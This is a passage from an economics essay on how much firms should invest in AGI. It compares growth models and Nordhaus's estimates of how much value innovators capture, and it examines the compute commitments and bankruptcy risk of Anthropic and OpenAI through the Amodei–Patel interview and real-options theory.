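*Y* = *A* × *K*^*s* × *L*^(1−*s*)

Here *L* is labour, *A* is productivity and *s* is the share of income that goes to capital. More output from the AI sector makes *A* grow faster, although each further gain is harder to achieve. It also raises *s* towards a fixed upper limit that the modellers chose. The rise in *s* represents automation, with machines taking over more of the work.

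The model has two versions. In the cautious one, AI affects the economy about as much as earlier computer and communications technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8%. In the optimistic one, AI's effect resembles that of an industrial revolution, and growth is 4.1% in 2100.

In the cautious version without climate damage, the best rate of AI investment first falls and then rises. It is about 2.1% of output in 2050 and 3.7% in 2100. The paper attributes this path to faster productivity growth combined with a larger role for capital. At today's world output, 2% would be about $2.2 trillion a year, but it is less than a tenth of the share that the planner in *GATE* invests in 2025.

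In DICE-AI, unlike in the other two models, growth can also reduce AI spending. A larger economy and more data centres produce more emissions, which damage the economy and lower the return on AI. In the optimistic version, the best investment rate in 2100 is 5.1% with today's weak climate policies, but 12.7% if governments limit warming to 2°C. Climate policy therefore increases AI investment, even though it makes data centres more expensive to run.

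### Which assumptions drive the differences

The three models differ most in these respects:

| | Davidson's model | *GATE* | DICE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines AI spending | Rules set by the user | A planner | A planner |
| How far automation can go | All tasks | All tasks | Up to a limit on capital's share of income |
| What slows investment | Ceilings on spending | Adjustment costs and curvature | Harder ideas, climate damage and curvature |
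| Best AI investment | Not calculated | 24% of output in 2025 | About 2% of output in 2050 (cautious version) |

The planner in *GATE* invests over ten times as much as the planner in DICE-AI, probably mostly because they expect different things from AI. Both maximise the welfare of a representative household, so the presence of a planner can't explain the gap. The planner in *GATE* can use chips as workers and expects to automate every task within a few decades, while the planner in DICE-AI invests in a gradual improvement in productivity. DICE-AI's modellers also chose its growth rates in advance, from studies of AI's likely effects and the history of earlier technologies, so its low investment rate is not independent evidence against explosive growth.

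The saving effect reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. With *θ* at 1.5, raising growth from 1.8% to 2.1% increases the return that savers demand by less than half a percentage point, and raising it to 4.1% increases that return by about 3.5 points. Growth of 30% increases it by more than 40 points, but in *GATE* the returns on AI are high enough to justify the saving.

A private developer would find it harder to deliver such returns, because it can repay savers only from the share of the benefits it keeps. In the earlier example, savers wanted $20 in year 15 for each dollar invested today. If the developer kept only a quarter of the benefits, the project would have to produce $80 in benefits for each dollar invested.

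## How much of the benefit investors can capture

By historical standards, a developer would be doing extremely well to keep a quarter of the benefits of its invention. Customers get part of the gain from the first day, because nobody buys a service that costs as much as it is worth to them. Then rivals copy the product and undercut its price, so customers get more. Some knowledge spreads without any sale, as researchers change employers and papers describe new methods. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. The spillover add-on in *GATE* covers only the spillovers that come from research.

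Investors also have to guess what governments will do about very large profits. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* proposes a surcharge on commercial AI use, higher taxes on data centres and a levy on firms that replace many workers with AI. The prospect of such taxes can discourage investment before any becomes law. If investors see a 30% chance that a government will take 80% of the profits from AGI, their expected profits fall by 24%.

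### Nordhaus's estimate

The economist William Nordhaus estimated the capture share for American business in a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He examined how profits changed when productivity rose between 1948 and 2001. Profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept the savings from better methods, but not if competition passed those savings on through lower prices.

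Most of the gain from innovation went into lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2% of the social benefit. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators keep a tiny fraction.

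A simple formula shows how an initial 7% can become 2.2%:

capture share = *α* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*)

Here *α* is the share that innovators keep at first, *λ* is the yearly rate at which they lose it, and *r* is the discount rate minus the growth rate of the benefits. With *α* at 7%, *λ* at 20% and *r* at 9%, the result is 2.2%.

The 2.2% capture share may also be too low for explosive growth. With *θ* = 2 and growth of 30%, the benefits of AI lose value at 32% a year, so most of their value comes in the first few years, before rivals have taken much of the profit. Putting 32% into the formula gives a capture share of 4.3%.

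Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is also an average over every kind of innovation, including better management, which firms can rarely keep to themselves. A patented drug probably earns its inventor a much larger share of its benefits. His method relies on recorded profits, so it misses gains that innovators receive as high salaries, which are common in AI. The 20% rate of loss is based on judgement rather than measurement.

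### What the capture share does to the budget

If investors receive a share *s* of the benefits, their best outlay is *P* = *sV*/*κ*. With a share of 2.2%, investors should spend $1.3 trillion, compared with $59 trillion for society as a whole. If inputs grow faster, the figures are $0.8 trillion and $37 trillion. The share counts income after the cost of serving customers but before the cost of research, because research is already part of the outlay.

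The same rule can be used in reverse, to find the capture share that would justify a planned outlay. Anthropic could spend as much as $807 billion over ten years under the computing agreements it has signed, some of which are conditional, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Amodei gave rough figures for the whole industry in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thought companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, and that this would roughly triple each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a yearly cost of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. With the middle of each range and a 6% discount rate, the cost over those four years has a present value of about $4.8 trillion.

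| Outlay | Amount | Share needed if the social optimum is $59 trillion | Share needed if it is $37 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreements, undiscounted | $0.8 trillion | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Ten years at the largest firms' 2025 rate | $2.3 trillion | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Amodei's figures for the industry, 2026–2029 | $4.8 trillion | 8% | 13% |

One entry matches Nordhaus's estimate exactly, but this proves very little. With *θ* at 1 instead of 2, explosive growth and *κ* = 1, the share needed for Anthropic's agreements would be only 0.07%. With *θ* at 2 but growth of only 3% after arrival, it would be about 6%. Someone could therefore choose assumptions that make AI spending look too high or too low. The table also compares one company's contracts with a budget meant to cover everyone, and part of the money will pay for serving ordinary customers, which may not bring AGI any closer.

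### What users gain from today's AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence on who benefits from current AI. They asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value of a month's access.

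| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average payment needed per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Consumer surplus is what people gain from a product beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that consumer surplus from generative AI reached $183 billion in a July 2026 survey. The number of users was still growing, but the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

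For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at $14.2 billion in 2025. They describe this as an upper bound for American revenue, although their source is a Gartner forecast of worldwide end-user spending on generative AI models. If that figure is right, developers received at most 11% of the sum of revenue and surplus in 2025. Two members of the team, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), had earlier compared an estimated $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue, which puts revenue at 7% of the total.

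Developers don't keep all of their revenue as profit, however. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after paying the costs of serving its models in the first half of 2025, and 85% a year later. If every developer had kept 12% of that $14.2 billion, their share of the gain would be about 1.4%, close to Nordhaus's figure. If they had kept 85%, it would be about 9%.

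The survey could overstate the surplus, because respondents knew that the offer was hypothetical and people who take online surveys may care more about digital tools than others do. It could also understate the surplus, because 12% refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that amount. Half of users would give up a month of AI for about $11, well below the average. Most of the value therefore belongs to a minority, and a developer that charges everyone the same price can't capture much of it.

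More importantly, the survey question was about losing every AI tool at once, but a developer can charge only for how much better its tool is than the next-best one. The survey found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Developers may capture a different share of the benefit from businesses than from consumers. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) attributes much of the growth to companies that use Claude for software and office work. The Indian Express reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900. The businesses presumably gain more than they pay. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* cites interviews about 51 corporate deployments, in which median productivity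 rose by 71% where AI agents referred only some cases to people. It argues that such gains go to the companies that use AI and eventually to their customers. But there is no equivalent of the Stanford consumer survey for businesses, so the developers' share of the benefit to businesses is unknown.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge for older capabilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted, for each major open-weight release, the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the gap had grown to 93 days.

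Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's own index, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But its private tests often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, which may have made the open models look worse than they are.

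Imitation could also become harder. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where developers now have less access to rented American chips. American companies have also strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months, which is three times Raschka's latest figure but still much shorter than the 20-year term of a patent.

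Prices fall quickly too. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the cheapest models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. Their price fell from $20 per million tokens (the units of text that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Developers are still cutting prices. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges 20% less for Claude Fable 5.2 than it did for the weaker Fable 5.1. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, the Chinese developer MiniMax claims a 70% cost reduction in an update.

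Users gain when prices fall, but developers don't necessarily lose profits, because their costs have fallen too. Anthropic says it cut the cost of using two of its models in September 2026 "while preserving our margins". Its customers also keep paying for the best model even when slightly older capabilities are available for much less. Interconnects says this is because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

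### Whether a few developers can keep prices up

Amodei expects this to last. In his interview with Patel, he compared AI to cloud computing, where three or four companies earn moderate profits because entering the market takes enormous capital and rare skills. A newcomer with $100 billion would mainly lower everyone's profits, including its own. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should weaken price competition further.

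He referred to Cournot competition, the standard model of an industry with few firms. Each firm chooses how much to sell, knowing that more output lowers the price for all of them. With *N* identical firms, constant running costs and a straight demand curve, the firms' share of the total gain, before fixed costs such as research, is:

2/(*N* + 2)

One firm keeps 67% of the benefit, three firms together keep 40%, and ten keep 17%. If AGI worked like this, three developers would together capture about 18 times Nordhaus's 2.2%, and the investors' budget would rise from $1.3 trillion to about $24 trillion.

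*The AGI Windfall Mirage* argues almost the opposite, that cheap, good-enough models will take most of the market and the first developer of AGI will keep little of its value. Its main historical example is Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom. Cisco's shares lost more than 85% of their value after March 2000 and didn't return to their peak until December 2025, although its revenue kept growing. The example is a good warning about share prices, but weaker evidence about how much of a technology's value its developer can keep. Cisco's investors lost money because they had paid too much for a profitable company, which may still have kept a large share of the benefits of its routers.

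Anthropic's accounts so far give Amodei some support, because a company that keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying serving costs isn't selling a commodity. But Anthropic reports that customers want more computing than it can supply, so part of the margin may come from a chip shortage that new data centres will end. Partner fees and marketing reduce the 85 cents to 66, and research takes almost all of that. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year, despite its first quarterly operating profit, of close to $1 billion.

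Patel pressed Amodei on this point, suggesting that a developer that stopped training new models might make a profit for two months but would then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. Amodei replied that training costs would eventually stop growing so fast, since computing can't outgrow the economy forever, and that revenue would then cover them. Patel's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that algorithmic advances already spread unusually fast and AGI would make the intelligence needed to reproduce them abundant. Amodei accepted that if AI models could build AI models, that ability might spread through the whole economy and leave nobody with a protected position, though he expects this only long after AGI.

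The capture share depends heavily on how quickly developers' initial share of the gain erodes. Suppose three developers keep 40% of the gain from AGI at first, as in the Cournot model, but lose half of what remains every four months, about the current lag of open-weight models. By the formula that reproduced Nordhaus's estimate, they would capture 1.7% of the total with *r* at 9%, and 5.3% with *r* at 32%. Developers could therefore have high margins today and still capture a very low share of the gain from AGI. To capture a large share, they would need to keep their lead for years after AGI arrives, and investors can't infer from today's steady stream of new models whether they could.

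### Paying for an earlier date

If investors capture only a few percent of the benefits, other people could still pay for the rest of the value of earlier arrival. Ordinary sales are a poor way to collect that payment, because a customer who buys a service in 2032 usually pays nothing extra for getting it then instead of in 2033.

AI developers already pay their suppliers for earlier delivery when they book computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The supplier can build sooner because it has a committed buyer. Governments made similar advance commitments to buy COVID-19 vaccines.

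In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that factories able to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year were worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course (enough doses to vaccinate one person). Manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40 per course, so even their revenue was less than 1% of the benefit. Extra capacity was worth much less, because the existing factories would have reached most people eventually. Another billion courses a year would have brought benefits of $576 to $989 per course, which is still at least 14 times the highest price.

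An invented example shows why manufacturers wouldn't build enough by themselves. Suppose a vaccine has a 20% chance of working, and a $1 billion factory must be built before the trials finish. If the vaccine works, the factory supplies 50 million people who would otherwise have waited. If each of them gains $576 from getting it sooner, the total is $28.8 billion, so the expected benefit is about $5.8 billion. A manufacturer that earns $20 per course expects only $0.2 billion, which is less than the factory costs, so it doesn't build. A government that pays for the factory can expect a public benefit of almost six times what it spends, even though there is an 80% chance that the vaccine fails and the factory is useless.

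Buyers have several ways to make such a payment:

- **Prepaid capacity.** The buyer pays for factories before anyone knows whether the product works, as the American programme Operation Warp Speed did for several vaccines. An order for doses alone rewards speed less, because a manufacturer can fill it slowly from a small factory.
- **Advance purchase.** The buyer promises to pay only if the product succeeds. In July 2020, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses after authorisation and delivery.
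- **Advance market commitment.** Donors promise to add to the price of a future product if poor countries choose to buy it. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis.
- **Prize.** The sponsor pays for reaching a goal, and can make the prize smaller with every month of delay.

With a shrinking prize, the developer's incentive depends on how fast the prize falls, not on its size. Suppose a government offers a prize for AGI that loses $500 billion of present value each year and reaches zero after ten years. With a capture share of 2.2% and *V* at $59 trillion, arrival a year earlier is worth $1.3 trillion to investors without the prize and $1.8 trillion with it. Under the rule with *κ* = 1, their spending rises by $0.5 trillion, and AGI arrives about four months sooner. Those four months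 would be worth about $19 trillion to society. The government would pay $1.5 trillion if AGI arrived in year seven, most of it for progress that would have happened anyway.

### Why a contract for AGI would be hard to write

A vaccine contract can define success using a trial that measures how many people fall ill. AGI has no comparable measure, and people define it in very different ways. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would also train its models to pass whatever test the contract named. Microsoft and OpenAI, whose partnership terms depended partly on when OpenAI reached AGI, agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim that it had. A panel can settle a dispute between two companies, but investors would have to trust a panel that might not exist yet to award a trillion dollars ten years later.

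The pneumococcal commitment worked under easier conditions. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) distinguishes technologically close products from distant ones. Pneumococcal vaccines were close, so donors could describe what they wanted and mainly needed to get factories built. For a distant product, the sponsor has to write the specification before anyone knows what the product will look like. If the specification is too strict, the developer of a useful system earns nothing, while a loose one makes the sponsor pay for a system that can't do most people's work.

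A government could avoid having to define transformative AI by paying for data centres instead, because it can count chips. But the owners might use the data centres to serve ordinary customers, or might have built them anyway. Private companies already plan to spend trillions, so much of a subsidy could replace their money instead of adding to it.

The government would also have to keep its promise after AGI was built, when it would have little reason to pay the developer another trillion dollars and voters might prefer to tax the company. Donors made the pneumococcal pledges legally binding, which is much easier with $1.5 billion than with a sum close to a country's annual budget. Each country would also prefer that another one paid, since the benefits would cross borders.

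Finally, a regulator had to approve the vaccines that governments bought before anyone received them. A contract that paid developers more for each month earlier that AGI arrived would make every month of safety testing cost them money, unless it also specified which tests the system had to pass.

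## Uncertain dates, irreversible purchases and bankruptcy

Even a developer that expected to keep a large share of the gain from AGI might limit its spending, because it has to commit to buying computing power before it knows when customers will pay for it. The calculations so far compare average benefits with average costs, but a company also has to survive if the revenue comes late. Amodei gives this as the main reason Anthropic doesn't buy far more computing power.

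### The exchange between Patel and Amodei

In their February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel he was 90% sure that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he put at roughly 50%, that it would take only one to three years. Patel asked how this fitted with Anthropic's caution about buying chips. Systems that could do everything a Nobel laureate does would have a market worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expects them soon should want the biggest data centre it can get.

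Amodei answered that he was more certain about the technology than about the revenue, which might take another year or two, or even five, to reach the trillions. An AI system could invent a cure quickly, but someone would still have to manufacture the drug and get regulators to approve it.

He said Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he would have to order computing early in 2026 to have it by the end of 2027. Ordering $1 trillion of computing a year for five years would commit the company to spending $5 trillion. If revenue then came to only $800 billion a year, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

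The $800 billion case is his least convincing one, because a company with that much revenue could probably raise money to cover a gap of $200 billion. In his other cases, the gap is much larger. With fivefold growth, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion, leaving the company short by $750 billion a year. With tenfold growth that started a year late, revenue would be $100 billion and the gap would be $900 billion a year.

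Patel replied that he would happily pay $5 trillion to run an actual country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies, or work on AI research and improve themselves. This reply is strong because systems that capable could solve some of the problems that slow adoption. But the companies they started would also need customers and permits, and money earned from better AI next year would arrive too late to pay this year's bill for chips.

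Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing would achieve substantially more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei accepted there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Later in the interview, he added that returns to computing are logarithmic, so each further dollar buys less progress. Raising research's share of a developer's computing from 50% to 70% would make its next model only 1.4 times as large. Patel objected that returns on a genius could still be very high even as they diminish.

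Both are right about different things. If computing power triples every year, as Amodei estimates for the industry, spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion puts a developer about 1.1 years ahead. The logarithm determines the length of that lead, but the lead could still be worth an enormous amount of money. The logarithm also applies only to training better models. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a finished model, and the value of those copies is limited by how much work customers have for them.

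Finally, Amodei argued that nobody could buy $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027 because the chips don't exist. The shortage explains why nobody has bought that much, but it is also a reason to order early. Patel answered that anyone forecasting one to three years would still want that much by 2029 at the latest. Amodei said the industry was on course for several trillion dollars of computing a year by 2028 or 2029.

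Patel concluded that Amodei's caution made sense to him, but only because he himself thought the geniuses were a long way off. In his view, Anthropic's purchases would suit someone who expected trillions of dollars of revenue in ten years. Amodei disagreed and predicted trillions before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

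A company that planned for this slow case and placed orders one to two years ahead would not need to order trillions of dollars of computing before 2028. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's 2026 orders whether Amodei believes his forecast. Patel's point still has some force, because the slow case is the latest that Amodei finds plausible, and a company that planned for his central forecast would order sooner.

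### A purchase that pays on average and ruins the firm half the time

An invented example, in billions of dollars, shows why a company might plan for the slow case. Demand for AI has an even chance of arriving on time or late, and the firm must choose now between two purchases of computing:

| Purchase | Revenue if on time | Revenue if late | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 | 400 |
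| 300 | 750 | 300 | 225 |

The large purchase has the higher average profit, but it loses 700 if demand is late. Suppose a loss of this size puts the firm out of business, so that it also loses everything it could have earned after this purchase. If those future earnings are worth *F*, the large purchase is worth 400 + *F*/2 and the small one is worth 225 + *F*. The small purchase is better if *F* exceeds 350.

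Limited liability changes this result, because a company's owners can't lose more than they have put in. Suppose they have put in 100. The large purchase then earns them 1,500 if demand is on time and loses them 100 if it is late, while suppliers and lenders bear the other 600 of the loss. The owners' average profit is 700, so *F* now has to exceed 950 before they prefer the small purchase.

Suppliers who understood this would charge more. To break even, they would need an extra 600 whenever demand came on time. The owners' average profit would fall back to 400, and the threshold to 350. Limited liability therefore favours the larger bet only if suppliers underestimate the risk or have another reason to accept it.

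The odds matter even more. This table shows how large *F* has to be for the small purchase to win:

| Chance that demand is on time | Owners bear the whole loss | Owners can lose only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 600 |
| 50% | 350 | 950 |
| 60% | 875 | 1,475 |
| 70% | 1,750 | 2,350 |
| 80% | 3,500 | 4,100 |
| 90% | 8,750 | 9,350 |

The first entry is zero because the extra 700 of computing earns 1,750 if demand arrives on time and nothing if it is late, so it needs a 40% chance of on-time demand to break even. In the interview, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during 2026. He presumably put the chance of $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027 well below 40%. If so, and if the returns resembled those in the example, the trillion-dollar purchase would have lost money on average, which was reason enough to reject it even without the threat of bankruptcy.

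A firm with a valuable future should also be more careful. Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in December 2025. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (Anews, 2026) reports a market value of about $2 trillion at the end of the company's first day of trading in November 2026. If these valuations are a rough guide to *F*, the large purchase required a 46% chance of timely demand at the first valuation and requires a 72% chance at the second.

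The example can also include Patel's remark about a competitor buying a trillion. Suppose a firm that buys too little falls behind when demand comes on time, and keeps only half of its future value. The threshold then doubles from 350 to 700. If falling behind destroyed the firm, either purchase would ruin it half the time, and the large one would always be the better choice because it earns more.

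A developer's bankruptcy is a smaller loss for society than for the developer, because a new owner can still run the chips. A social planner would therefore mostly ignore *F* and choose the large purchase at even odds. Fear of bankruptcy, like the low capture share, may lead a market to spend less than a planner would.

Companies with other profitable businesses face less risk of bankruptcy. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasts Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with the $200 billion that Amazon and the up to $185 billion that Alphabet plan in capital spending for 2026 alone. Amazon and Alphabet can survive a few bad years in AI, but some developers that rent computing power from them might not.

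### What it is worth to wait

The example gave the firm only two choices. A third is to buy 300 now, see whether demand arrives, and buy another 700 if it does. If the later purchase cost and earned the same as an early one, average profit would be 750 instead of 400, with no risk of ruin. The average rises by 350 because the firm avoids wasting 700 in the half of cases where demand doesn't arrive.

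Economists call such a choice a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. An irreversible purchase uses up the chance to learn more first, so a project has to be worth more than its price before the firm should buy. In their basic model, where a project's value rises and falls at random, the firm should wait until the value reaches *h* times the price:

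*h* = *β*/(*β* − 1), with *β* = *m* + √(*m*² + 2*r*/*σ*²) and *m* = 1/2 + (*δ* − *r*)/*σ*²

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures how much the project's value varies in a year, and *δ* is the share of that value the firm loses by waiting a year.

- With *r* and *δ* at 4% and *σ* at 20%, *h* is 2, so the project has to be worth twice its price.
- If *σ* rises to 60%, which may be closer to the uncertainty about AI, *h* rises to 6.3.
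- If waiting also costs 30% of the value each year, *h* falls to about 1.7.

The case for waiting therefore depends as much on what the firm could lose by delaying as on uncertainty. If it waits, it may find that computing capacity is scarce. In the example, waiting beats the large purchase only if the firm has at least a one-in-three chance of finding the extra computing when it wants it. If the firm is sure to find it, waiting is better only if the price has no more than doubled. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it competes for computing with some of the world's richest technology companies.

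Waiting also fails when developers can get the information only by building. They can't find out whether a larger training run works without running it. Similarly, the planner in *GATE*'s uncertainty add-on discovers a limit on automation only by training past it. A developer can learn from others that build first, but not if they all wait. A developer that waits can also lose the market to rivals.

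A developer can avoid part of this problem by signing contracts that it can cancel. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, however little computing it uses. But after early 2027 it can cancel its agreement for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, on 90 days' notice. At full delivery Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period would cost it roughly $9 billion. SpaceXAI can cancel too, and might do so when computing is scarce and it needs the capacity for its own models.

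### Anthropic's year

Amodei said in February that Anthropic's purchases would cover strong growth but not another full tenfold year. Revenue then grew faster than a tenfold annual rate. On a tenfold path from $9 billion at the end of 2025, annualised revenue would have been about $16 billion in early April. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Revenue Explodes to $30Bn as Enterprise Demand for Claude Triples* reports that it had passed $30 billion by then. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*, it was over $65 billion by July, which is about twice the level on the tenfold path.

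For those months, Anthropic had bought too little computing capacity. Its high margins made turning customers away expensive, and the shortage was slow to fix. An agreement with Google and Broadcom, announced in April, would not supply any chips until 2027, and the short-term capacity Anthropic bought instead usually costs more.

Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, investors cut their forecasts for the end of the year to about $74 billion, and the company's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. If the $74 billion is annualised revenue, as seems likely, revenue would grow about eightfold over 2026. A commitment to spend $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027 would be about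 five times the 2028 revenue target. Amodei was too cautious about 2026 but was right to refuse that commitment.

How much the caution cost depends on why growth slowed, which is still unclear. The shortage of computing that Anthropic reports may be one reason. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* points to weaker demand, because large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have pushed staff towards in-house tools and many companies now limit what engineers spend on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors for a while. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third, so capacity grew faster than sales. A shortage of chips alone would not explain that, though some of the new capacity probably went to research.

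Anthropic has used its option to wait largely in line with the theory, buying more once it had seen the revenue. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June. By 30 September, its total commitments were $895.4 billion, which, unlike the earlier two figures, includes equipment leases. Anthropic, which had been the cautious company in February, has now committed to spend more than thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

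Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned.

Even so, Anthropic could survive several years without revenue growth. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, about half of its commitments, or roughly $450 billion, fall due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until then, it would total $288 billion. Sales and marketing, at their recent share of revenue, would reduce that to about $233 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before its flotation, in which investors bought $81 billion of shares. Adding both to the remaining revenue gives $445 billion,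 which is almost enough to pay for the computing but not for salaries as well. Cancelling the SpaceXAI agreement would help. A large fall in revenue would be much more dangerous. Even slower growth could increase the risk of default, the company warns, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### OpenAI's larger bet

Amodei suggested that some competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet", and many people thought he meant OpenAI. At the time, Anthropic reportedly planned at least 10 gigawatts of computing over the next few years. OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025 alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*.

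OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of 30 gigawatts at $1.4 trillion. A week after the interview, Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a target of about $600 billion through 2030. The two figures may cover different periods, so the lower one isn't necessarily a cut. Anthropic has about $450 billion due by 2030, so it is no longer far behind OpenAI.

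OpenAI argues for the larger bet on the grounds that computing brings in revenue. In ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, points out that the company's computing power and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. She believes that more computing would have brought faster growth. But both would also have risen if revenue had paid for the computing. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, so revenue and computing spending don't have to grow at the same rate.

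| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation, November 2026 | about $2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The OpenAI results come from press reports of an investor presentation, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports the valuation at which OpenAI had just raised $11 billion. A company whose losses exceed its revenue can evidently keep operating as long as investors cover those losses.

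Some investors have kept the option to wait. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in February, $35 billion reportedly depends on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). This condition protects Amazon but gives OpenAI less help if both milestones come late.

Suppliers have also taken on part of the risk, like those who bear the 600 in the example. When OpenAI's deals reached about $1 trillion in October 2025, the analyst Gil Luria said that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments" and that many big companies now had a stake in its success, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*. Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion contract with OpenAI that starts in 2027. According to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, Oracle sold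 $10 billion of shares and borrowed another $10 billion in early November, at interest rates of 7% to 8.5%. Oracle would still owe its lenders if OpenAI couldn't pay.

OpenAI's survival so far is only weak evidence against Amodei's warning about a year in which demand arrives late, because its revenue grew by about 50% in the latest quarter. In a year of late demand, developers would all need new money at the same time, from investors who had just learned that their forecasts were wrong.

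## When earlier arrival may bring catastrophe
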